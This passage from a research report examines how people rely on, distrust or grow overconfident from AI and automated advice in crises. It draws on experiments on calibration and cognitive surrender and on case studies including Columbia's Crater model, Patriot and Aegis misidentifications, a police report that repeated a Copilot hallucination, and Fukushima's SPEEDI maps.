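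An officer who listens only when the AI agrees with her has r = 0 and w = 0, so her accuracy stays at 70 percent in every crisis. She avoids the bad advice of the 40 percent system but gains nothing from the good advice of the 95 percent one. Agreement can still mislead her. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, they are right in 90 percent of the cases where they agree. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, that figure falls to 61 percent, which is below her own 70 percent, so she would be wrong to take its agreement as support.

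Pogrebna and Paul's workshop is useful for ideas about how groups use AI, but it can't serve as a measurement. They did not set out to test a model's accuracy. Much of what they report is participants' views on how real decision-makers would behave, and those views may reflect what the participants had already read about bias. All the groups also did the rounds in the same order, so practice with the scenario could explain any change between rounds.

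The workshop raised a difficulty that experiments on individuals miss. Participants noted that a questionable reading of the data could prevail because a confident person voiced it, and that it was socially difficult to reopen a provisional consensus. An adviser who thinks the AI is right may therefore have to contradict a general as well as change her own mind. r could be low in such a group even if most members would have followed the advice on their own.

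### The average across experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating content.

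The formula shows how this can happen. With the 80 percent system, the cautious officer improves on her own 70 percent but scores slightly below the AI, so she would have done better by copying it every time. The trusting officer beats the AI by less than half a percentage point, but someone who always knew whether to believe the officer or the AI would beat it by 14 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that people who know a task well can often tell when the AI is wrong. In a crisis, experienced fire officers would then be more likely to catch its mistakes than ministers facing their first flood. But most of these experiments did not involve crises, so their average result is weak evidence of how a general with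 ten minutes to decide would use AI advice.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study could detect. In the fifth crisis of Tao's experiment, the AI always advised launching on weak evidence, so he could find people following bad advice but not people rejecting good advice. *Black Box Warfare* compared soldiers' trust in AI with their trust in human officers, which doesn't show whether that trust was justified. The soldiers could have trusted the AI less than they trusted the officers and still have believed it too often.

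The stakes also matter, and not only because people are more cautious with machines when lives are at risk. People may follow a machine's warning and reject its recommendation to strike for the same reason, to avoid the mistake they fear most. For the Israeli personnel, doubting the AI meant holding fire, which spared civilians. A participant in Tao's experiment who doubted the AI also had to hold fire, but might have expected to lose a city. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop thought leaders might act "just in case" because failing to respond to a real attack seemed the worst possible error.

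A survey can't make participants feel these stakes. Tao points out that real leaders might check the evidence more carefully because so much depended on it, or less carefully because of stress. They may also have used the system for years without a serious failure, which would make it hard to believe that a new alarm was false. Tao's participants had seen the system work four times.

The task affects how much people know that the AI doesn't. A cadet can see the aircraft's tail for himself, and dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could hear patients breathing over the phone, but those in the Swedish trial had to choose between patients they had not spoken to. Neither trial shows whether the dispatchers relied on the AI the right amount, but those in the Swedish trial had more reason to rely on it.

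Training seems to help, but the evidence is limited because the cadets, who followed wrong advice less often than the public, were also better at the task. The difference could come from skill at recognising aircraft, knowledge of AI or a military habit of sticking to a decision. An army would need to know which before designing its training, because a course about AI won't help an officer who can't recognise the aircraft.

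How hard the advice is to check may explain more than any general attitude to machines. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was simple enough to settle a disagreement in seconds. Tao's participants had 105 seconds for 25 indicators, or about four seconds each if they did nothing else. People in the smoke in Robinette's experiment could have checked the robot's advice only by walking towards another exit. When checking is too difficult, people have to decide how far to trust the source instead of whether the particular advice is right.

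A good check is most useful when the officer and the AI disagree. If she follows the 80 percent system in every disagreement, she is right in 63 percent of them, whereas a conclusive check would make her right in all of them. She needs that check in only 38 of every 100 judgements. She would still be wrong in the 6 judgements where both she and the AI are wrong, because their agreement would give her no reason to check.

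## Does AI advice make decision-makers overconfident?

National security officials tend to be overconfident even without AI. AI advice makes this worse if it raises their confidence more than their accuracy.

### How sure officials are without AI

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Most answered in percentages, and some used the standard phrases for probability from US intelligence reports.

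| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| 10 percent | 32% |
| 90 percent | 57% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Even when officials were completely certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they lost the benefit by overstating their confidence. Of the statements they rated at 90 percent, 57 percent were true, so the average Brier score for those statements was 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354. If they had said 57 percent, the score would have been 0.245. Their average over all statements was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

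Errors in low probability estimates could matter more in an emergency. In the evacuation example, a mayor who hears that the risk is 10 percent has no reason to prefer staying or leaving. But if events that officials rate at 10 percent happen 32 percent of the time, the average loss is 32 units from staying and only 10 from leaving. The statements in Friedman's study were not about storms, so the 32 percent is only an illustration.

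The wording of a question also affects the answer. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent instead of 100. A minister who asks how likely a dam is to fail may therefore get a more alarming answer than one who asks how likely it is to hold.

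A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, better than the 0.291 of those who had not read it, almost entirely because they became more cautious. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question.

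Friedman's survey measured quick intuitions, since people put less effort into a survey than into a real assessment. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found them underconfident. He advises treating likely outcomes as closer to 60 percent than 90, and correcting other people's estimates in the same way. That correction would have made the Canadian forecasts worse, so a leader should check how an adviser's past estimates turned out before discounting the next one.

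### More detail, more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether clinicians' accuracy rises with their confidence as they learn more about a patient. His participants read a case history in stages and answered questions about the patient after each stage. The extra information raised their confidence far more than their accuracy. Experience may not explain this overconfidence, since earlier studies, including one of Oskamp's, had found experienced psychologists less confident in their diagnoses than less experienced people.

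A more detailed situation report could have the same effect, because many details make a conclusion more vivid without making it more likely. Suppose a duty officer thinks a bridge has a 60 percent chance of surviving the night, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An AI report then gives her the bridge's age, length, builder, daily traffic and a photograph. If these details have no bearing on the flood or the bridge's strength, her odds should not change. But if she multiplies her odds by 1.3 for each of the five details, she will end up at 1.5 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 5.6 to 1, or about 85 percent.

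A tired officer writing by hand would probably have left out most of those details, but a language model can easily add them. Oskamp studied psychological judgements, not emergencies, so this is an argument by analogy.

Language models can show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that learners would get each step of a problem right. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates were too high by an average of 0.325, and by 0.468 when it had more context. The extra context barely helped it distinguish success from failure, since the correlation between its estimates and the learners' results rose only from 0.03 to 0.10.

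### Executives and the Nvidia share price

An experiment with executives suggests that consulting a chatbot can increase overconfidence. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and asked each to forecast privately what the price would be in a month. A randomly chosen half then consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to anyone, while the rest discussed the question in small groups. Everyone then forecast again. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, summarises the results.

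| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Use of decimals in the forecast | More common | Less common |

The accuracy result depends heavily on what Nvidia's shares happened to do, however many executives took part, because they were all forecasting the same stock a month ahead. A sharp rise could have made the ChatGPT group's optimism look justified. The change in optimism is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the final price.

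The researchers measured overconfidence by counting forecasts with decimals, which is a weak measure. A forecast of $142.37 suggests more confidence than one of $140, but an executive might have copied the cents from ChatGPT's answer. Asking executives for a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the price would have measured confidence more directly.

The experiment also can't show why ChatGPT had this effect. Çelebi lists several possible reasons, including that ChatGPT extended Nvidia's past rise into the future, that its detailed answers impressed the executives, and that people in the discussion groups moderated their views to avoid looking naive. ChatGPT had no live market data, so a system with current prices might have given different advice.

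### Where excess confidence comes from

Excess confidence can come from the model's estimate, from the way it words its answer, or from the user's sense of having checked. These can add up. For example, the evidence might support a 60 percent chance that a dam will hold, while the model's estimate is 70 percent. The model writes that it "expects the dam to hold", which a minister reads as 85 percent. She asks two follow-up questions, gets two fluent answers, feels that she has checked, and becomes 95 percent sure.

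If evacuating the valley is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 10 percent, the minister should evacuate at the true figure of 40 percent. She would also evacuate at the model's 30 percent, or at the 15 percent she took from its wording. She decides to leave people where they are only after her follow-up questions. A better calibrated model might not have changed her mind if its wording and her questions had still made her almost certain there would be no failure.

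### The model's own estimate

Tests without a user show how much overconfidence comes from the model itself. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast share returns over short periods. Individual shares tend to reverse after a rise or fall, but the models forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average but underestimated extreme gains, and their ranges were too narrow.

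According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, rewording the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly, even though the models had demonstrable knowledge of the theory of such biases. Adding "do not be overconfident" to a crisis team's prompt may therefore not solve the problem.

Extrapolation could be disastrous in a flood. A model that extended the trend in the Poyo ravine's three falling readings would have predicted an almost dry ravine that evening. Chen and colleagues tested share forecasts, and a hydrological model would also use upstream rainfall. But a minister who pastes three gauge readings into a chatbot is requesting much the same kind of forecast as the executives did.

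Asking the same model again gives little protection against its errors. GPT-4.1's estimates of learners' success correlated at about 0.77 across repeated runs, even though they were far too high and barely related to the actual results. An aide who got nearly the same figure three times might mistake the repeated error for confirmation.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while a version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on short trivia questions. Newer models may behave differently, so an agency would have to test the model it uses on the kinds of questions it asks.

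### How the answer sounds

Steyvers and colleagues also isolated the effect of wording. They measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer, a number users normally don't see. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

Participants who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models' answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one in about 75 to 78 percent of cases, while participants' confidence was higher for it in only 59 or 60 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The explanations therefore left out information that could have helped participants judge which answers to doubt.

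The size of the overestimate partly reflects how the researchers chose their questions. They sampled as evenly as they could across levels of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of the questions right. If participants were used to easier questions that chatbots usually get right, their high confidence was understandable. But that would not explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

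In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanation but kept the answer the same. Explanations that began with "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and those that began with "I am sure" raised it. Across the three models, participants were also more confident after reading long explanations than short ones (a median of 115 words versus 34 for GPT-3.5), but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong. They did at least as well at this with a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

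This is a direct reason to worry about long situation reports and about summaries that drop the word "unconfirmed" from a death toll. It also suggests that a short statement of uncertainty may help a minister more than another page of explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this simulation, participants' confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at spotting doubtful answers. Their own answers did not improve, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A minister could still benefit from knowing that an answer was doubtful, because she could send someone to inspect the dam.

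### The sense of having checked

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They tested for it with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

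In the first experiment, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to a random half of the questions and a tempting wrong one to the rest, each time with a short explanation. People who answered alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Average confidence was 65.3 percent without AI and 77.0 percent with it.

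Some of that rise in confidence was justified, because access to the AI also raised average accuracy. The table compares confidence with accuracy. Its last two rows show the estimated gap between them for an AI that is right more or less often than the one in the experiment.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| AI right half the time | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
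| AI right 80% of the time (estimate) | 63.1% | 77.0% | 13.9 points |
| AI right 40% of the time (estimate) | 47.3% | 77.0% | 29.7 points |

The estimates assume that confidence stays at 77 percent whatever the AI's accuracy. The experiment partly supports this, since participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. On that assumption, an AI that is right more than about two-thirds of the time would make people less overconfident than they are without it. But a leader who has become well calibrated with a good system might be just as confident when an unfamiliar crisis makes the system unreliable.

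Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests a milder effect. Participants rated their confidence after each question, averaging 82.2 percent on questions with AI available and 77.5 percent on the one question without it. Accuracy also rose by about three points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by only about one point. But participants answered all the questions in the same session, so using the AI may already have raised their confidence on the question without it.

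Participants in that experiment were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Still, each ten-point increase in a participant's confidence went with 22 percent higher odds of a correct answer. A leader therefore has reason to consider how sure an AI-assisted adviser is, even if the adviser is usually too sure.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the table, frequent users are those who opened the chatbot for at least two questions.

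| Share of correct answers | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One question without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users when the AI was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users when the AI was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Rushed users with a correct AI did much better than unhurried people without one, while rushed users with a faulty AI got only about one question in eight right. People chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may have differed from other participants in other ways. Shaw and Nave report how the time limit affected accuracy, but not how it affected confidence. Accuracy fell by 13 points across all questions with AI available, so if confidence had stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown by 13 points. But confidence may have fallen too, because rushed people may know that they are guessing.

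In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how 246 people judged their own work after using AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that these participants scored about 3 points above a baseline for people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

Those figures alone don't show that AI caused the overrating. A person might score 10 and expect 14 without AI, but score 13 and expect 17 with it. AI improves their score, but they overrate themselves by four points either way. The more distinctive finding is that people who do worst at a task usually overrate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared with AI. A minister therefore can't assume that her most capable advisers judge their AI-assisted work more accurately than her other advisers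 do.

In the same research, people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, according to a WBUR opinion piece (2026). This seems to conflict with Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft study, in which people with more background in AI made better use of its advice. Both results can be true, since someone may be good at rejecting a wrong answer and still overrate their total score.

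One explanation is that AI removes the difficulty that would normally make people stop and check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent answers have this effect, especially on novices. Because the review set out to collect harms, it is more useful for explaining them than for showing how common they are. Klein's fire officer, for example, might not have sensed that something was wrong if a report had explained away the odd quiet in the burning house.

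None of these experiments fully isolates how much confidence comes from people feeling that they have checked the AI's answer. Shaw and Nave assigned access to AI at random, so they can show that access raised confidence, but their chatbot also presented its wrong answers confidently, which may have contributed. Fernandes and colleagues measured how people rated their own scores, and those ratings could reflect pride in the finished work as well as a belief that they had checked it. Researchers could separate the effect by giving everyone the same AI text and letting only some people ask follow-up questions, with answers that add no new evidence. Any extra confidence in that group would come from asking the questions.

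### From logic puzzles to crisis rooms

Higher stakes might make leaders more careful than the participants in the AI experiments, most of whom risked nothing if they were wrong. When Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them at once whether they were right, accuracy with AI available rose from 49.6 to 63.3 percent and confidence did not reliably rise. But the payment and feedback were introduced together, so it's unclear which helped. Crisis leaders face far higher stakes but seldom learn within seconds that they were wrong.

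The findings of Steyvers and colleagues also apply less clearly to experts, because the study used difficult questions and recruited people who mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects. They are more relevant to a minister reading about dam engineering than to an experienced fire commander reading about a house fire. Some professionals may also trust AI too little for it to make them overconfident. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, for example, were reluctant to accept AI targeting advice.

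The CLEAR-Command experiment, which used firefighters' radio traffic, is closer to an emergency, although participants didn't have to command anyone. It can't show whether the AI summaries made them overconfident.

Leaders also rarely decide alone. Friedman notes that groups can correct their members' biases or make them worse, and the executives who talked to peers became more cautious. But if advisers have all read the same AI report, their agreement may rest on one model's estimate rather than on independent judgments.

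These participants also did not face an adversary who was trying to mislead them. Suppose a neighbouring state withdrew a few units each day for a week before a planned attack. A model that overextends trends would predict that the withdrawal would continue, and a minister who relied on it might be most confident of peace when the attack began.

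## In which crises was a model trusted too far, or wrongly ignored?

In most experiments, the decision-maker sees the advice directly. In a real crisis, it may pass through several people first, and any of them can leave out a warning. Official inquiries have traced how advice reached decision-makers in a few disasters. Only one of the cases here, British police's use of a chatbot, certainly involved AI in today's sense. The others involved an equation, a fallout simulation and two weapon systems that followed rules written by engineers.

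### Columbia and the Crater model

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Film showed the strike but not the damage. Engineers used Crater, a mathematical model that estimates how deep debris will cut into the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to Crater's result day by day.

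The Crater model grew out of a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid damage. Engineers had checked the later version against tests with small pieces of ice and foam, the largest about 3 cubic inches, slightly bigger than a golf ball. They tested nothing larger because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the largest volume tested. (At the time the engineers thought it might be 640 times.) If speed and materials stay the same, the depth of the hole in Crater's equation is proportional to:

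L^0.45 × d^0.55

In the equation, L is the length of the debris and d is its diameter. One test shape was a cylinder 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch in diameter. The engineers modelled the foam as a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches in diameter, for which the equation gives a hole almost 11 times as deep.

Tests on small pieces can't show whether those exponents hold for large ones. Suppose the true exponent for diameter were 0.65 instead of 0.55. For debris twice as wide as the test piece, Crater's estimate would be 7 percent too shallow, which hardly matters. The foam was 16 times as wide, and at that size the estimate would be 24 percent too shallow. The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were all within Crater's limits, so someone glancing at only those three inputs would have seen no problem.

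The engineer who ran Crater was certified but had used it only twice, and he had reservations about using it on this foam. He did not consult the more experienced team in California, which had handed over responsibility for the model that month.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. Taken at face value, this meant that hot gas might burn through to the aluminium frame. The engineers discounted the result because the equation ignored the tile's denser lower layer, and because in tests with small debris Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they regarded it as a conservative tool. They relied too heavily on this record of overestimating damage, since those tests could not show that Crater would also overestimate the damage from something 400 times larger.

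The team made a similar leap about the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. They used another equation, calibrated by earlier engineers with ice, which predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the panels. On one possible path, the foam hit them at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody ran another analysis of the panels.

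On the morning of 24 January, the doubts disappeared within two hours.

| Stage | What happened to the doubt |
|---|---|
| 7:00, engineers brief the manager Don McCormack | They stress that they don't know where the foam hit and that it is hundreds of times larger than the debris in Crater's database |
| 8:00, McCormack briefs the mission's managers | He mentions "a lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle, but not Crater's limits, and calls it the "official evaluation tool" |
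| Same meeting, the chair Linda Ham responds | "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage" |
| 8:59, a log entry sums up the meeting | There "appears to be no safety of flight issue" |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam |

McCormack had no slides, and none of the managers asked a technical question. He said the analysis was not complete, since one case was still to run. Two days later Rodney Rocha, a NASA chief engineer, wrote that he believed they had left Ham with the impression that the analysis was finished.

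Crater may not have changed the decision, however. It mostly gave the managers a technical reason for what they already believed. On 17 January, before any analysis had started, managers were already telling one another that the foam posed no safety issue. On the night of 23 January, a flight director emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The engineers did not present their results until the next morning. Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which might have settled what Crater could not, but the shuttle programme's managers declined to pursue them. Ham had said on 21 January that there was not much they could do about damage anyway.

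Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The foam had breached the leading edge of the wing, according to the board's summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Even a perfect estimate of tile damage would therefore have missed the damage that destroyed the shuttle. The board found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for judging debris damage, according to its list of findings, also on Spaceflight Now. It also described a rescue and repair that might have brought the crew home, so Ham's belief that nothing could be done was at least open to challenge.

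### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot down those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts the case, drawing partly on a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

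The US Army's trust in Patriot came largely from the 1991 Gulf War, when batteries fired at Iraqi ballistic missiles. Analysts later disputed how many missiles they had hit. Even if they had hit every one, that record would have been a poor guide to Patriot's performance in 2003, because shooting down missiles doesn't test whether a system can avoid firing on friendly aircraft.

In 2003 the system had to classify each object it tracked as friendly, unknown or enemy, in a sky full of allied aircraft. It used the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query. When most objects are friendly, even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. Suppose friendly aircraft cross a battery's radar 40,000 times, the system mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile, and the enemy fires ten missiles, all of which it detects. The system will raise 14 alarms, and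 four of them, or 29 percent, will be for friendly aircraft. An operator who has trained only against real missiles would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

The Patriot system classified both allied aircraft as threats. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had wrongly classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, so the operators had reason to think their own battery was the target.

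Only the operators could have questioned Patriot's identifications. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in this mode and a person approved firing at a track the system had misidentified. The Army's 2002 guidance made fully automatic firing the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics said the training relied on rote drills when operators needed to practise judgement.

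Kahn and colleagues present this as automation bias, and the training makes that plausible. But an operator who believes a missile is seconds away from his own crew may be right to fire even if he knows three alarms in ten are false. His trust is then reasonable given the information he has, and the fault lies in what the screen leaves out. The Defense Science Board likewise blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and procedures unsuited to the mission. Patriot sorted objects by fixed criteria and had not learned from data, so it was automation, not AI in today's sense.

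### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa was due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had to advise the city's safety advisory group, which brings together officials and emergency services, on whether the Israeli club's supporters could safely attend. The group recommended barring them from the match. Although the police were planning for a risky event rather than responding to a disaster, the stakes were high, the date was fixed, and they had only part of the information they needed.

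The police used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, as a search tool. Their written report of 24 October stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, interviewed 20 people and reviewed about 200 documents for *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). One interviewee traced the false statement to a Copilot search. The inspection report describes no test of whether Copilot was reliable enough for intelligence work.

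Readers might have doubted the answer if they had known it came from a chatbot, but the police report stated it as plain fact. Some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, apparently did not know where the answer came from either. He told MPs that the force had not used AI and blamed a Google search, then admitted in a letter that the source was Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

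The invented match attracted most of the attention, but Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies. Most of these concerned violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, and they made the supporters look more dangerous than the evidence suggested.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, according to their commanders |
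| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report contains a single report of an assault on one driver |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

A person could have made some of these errors without AI. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The British officer at that video meeting threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so nobody can check whether he confused the two.

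However, AI may have contributed more than the West Ham sentence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It does not identify those claims in that passage, but it notes that senior officers later repeated the inaccurate information to the safety group and to Parliament.

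The invented match did not cause the original ban, because the safety group made its recommendation on 16 October, eight days before the report that contained the match. But the group's chair intended to use that report to reconsider the ban from scratch, so the error could have helped to keep it in place. The claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more. The police had first planned to admit the supporters, and their assessment of the Amsterdam violence was the "tipping point" that changed their minds. AI may have helped to cause the ban if someone queried Copilot about Amsterdam before 16 October. If the query came later, AI only helped the police to defend a decision the group had already made.

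Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. The committee adds that the police had intelligence they rated as reliable that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but they played down this risk and focused their advice on the danger from the visitors. Politics may also have played a part. The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs* reports the committee's finding that local councillors had a "disproportionate opportunity to exert influence". A more accurate search tool would have removed the West Ham match and perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam, but the police would still have been collecting evidence for one side.

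Guildford is no longer chief constable. In September 2026 the police conduct watchdog was still investigating him and three others for possible gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down

People can also miss correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles much as Patriot does.

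The Navy used its system very differently from the Army. Several sailors helped identify each aircraft, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was running automatically. Navy training also warned that the equipment for exchanging identification codes might malfunction. Under a 1991 manual, crews had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the right code. The manual was written three years after the disaster, so it is evidence of the Navy's general outlook but not of this crew's orders.

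Aegis had to help the crew decide whether an approaching aircraft was a threat. Kahn and colleagues write that it worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The Navy's own investigation supports the claim that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but not that Aegis had identified it as civilian. The aircraft sent a transponder code of the type airliners use, but military aircraft can send such codes too.

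The crew nevertheless reported a descending military aircraft. They had reason to fear one, because they were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

This mistake probably was not algorithm aversion, since Aegis gave the crew no clear advice to reject. It showed the altitude as a number, and the crew could tell it was rising only by comparing readings. The sailors reported a descent, so they either misread the number or did not check it again. Displaying the word "climbing" might have stopped them, although people under that much stress can overlook words too.

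The Navy's downing of Flight 655 weakens the case that the Army could have avoided its errors by copying the Navy. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis were similar systems run under opposite policies, and both services shot down aircraft that were no threat. Both systems followed set rules and were not AI in today's sense.

### Fallout maps at Fukushima

During the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japanese officials made almost no use of SPEEDI, a simulation designed for such emergencies. Japan developed it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to predict where the wind will carry radioactive material and how large a dose people will receive. Emergency plans assumed that officials would consult SPEEDI before ordering an evacuation, and they had used it in drills. But the drills did not test it under the conditions of 2011, because the organisers of a drill can decide how much radiation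 escapes and when.

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, nobody could supply those figures because the loss of power had cut off the data from the reactors. SPEEDI's operators instead assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount used as a unit, and reran the model repeatedly as the weather changed.

The resulting maps showed the direction of the fallout but not the dose. In such a model, a release a million times larger makes the concentration a million times higher at every point on the map. An official could therefore see that a village lay downwind, but not whether its people should leave, stay indoors or carry on as normal.

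At Fukushima, officials who knew of this weakness tended to regard the maps as unusable, and their doubts kept the maps from reaching the ministers who were ordering evacuations. In the Columbia case, the engineers' result did reach senior managers, but without the doubts about it.

Without the maps, the government evacuated people within 3 kilometres of the plant, then 10, then 20. Many residents of the town of Namie went northwest to the Tsushima district, which was outside the evacuation zone. They were still there on 15 March, when wind and rain brought heavy contamination to the area. The government published its first SPEEDI map on 23 March, although the US military had been receiving results since 14 March.

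Two official inquiries disagreed about whether the SPEEDI maps would have helped. The government's investigation committee thought that, even without dose estimates, the maps would have let towns choose a better time and direction to evacuate. Japan's parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that, without data on the release, SPEEDI's results were not accurate enough to base the first evacuation orders on.

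Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose the wind blows out to sea until noon and then toward the northwest until evening. People can safely drive northwest if the reactor leaks in the morning, but they will travel with the fallout if it leaks in the afternoon. SPEEDI could forecast the wind but not when the reactor would leak, so a mayor who saw only the morning's map would have sent people the wrong way if the leak came in the afternoon.

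The parliamentary commission is therefore more convincing about the first day or two. Namie's residents began to arrive in Tsushima on 12 March, and a map of that day's wind could not have shown where a release on 15 March would go. But for 15 March itself, the government committee has the better argument. By then everyone knew that the plant was releasing radiation. A map showing the wind turning northwest, even without dose estimates, could have prompted people in Tsushima to leave or at least stay indoors.

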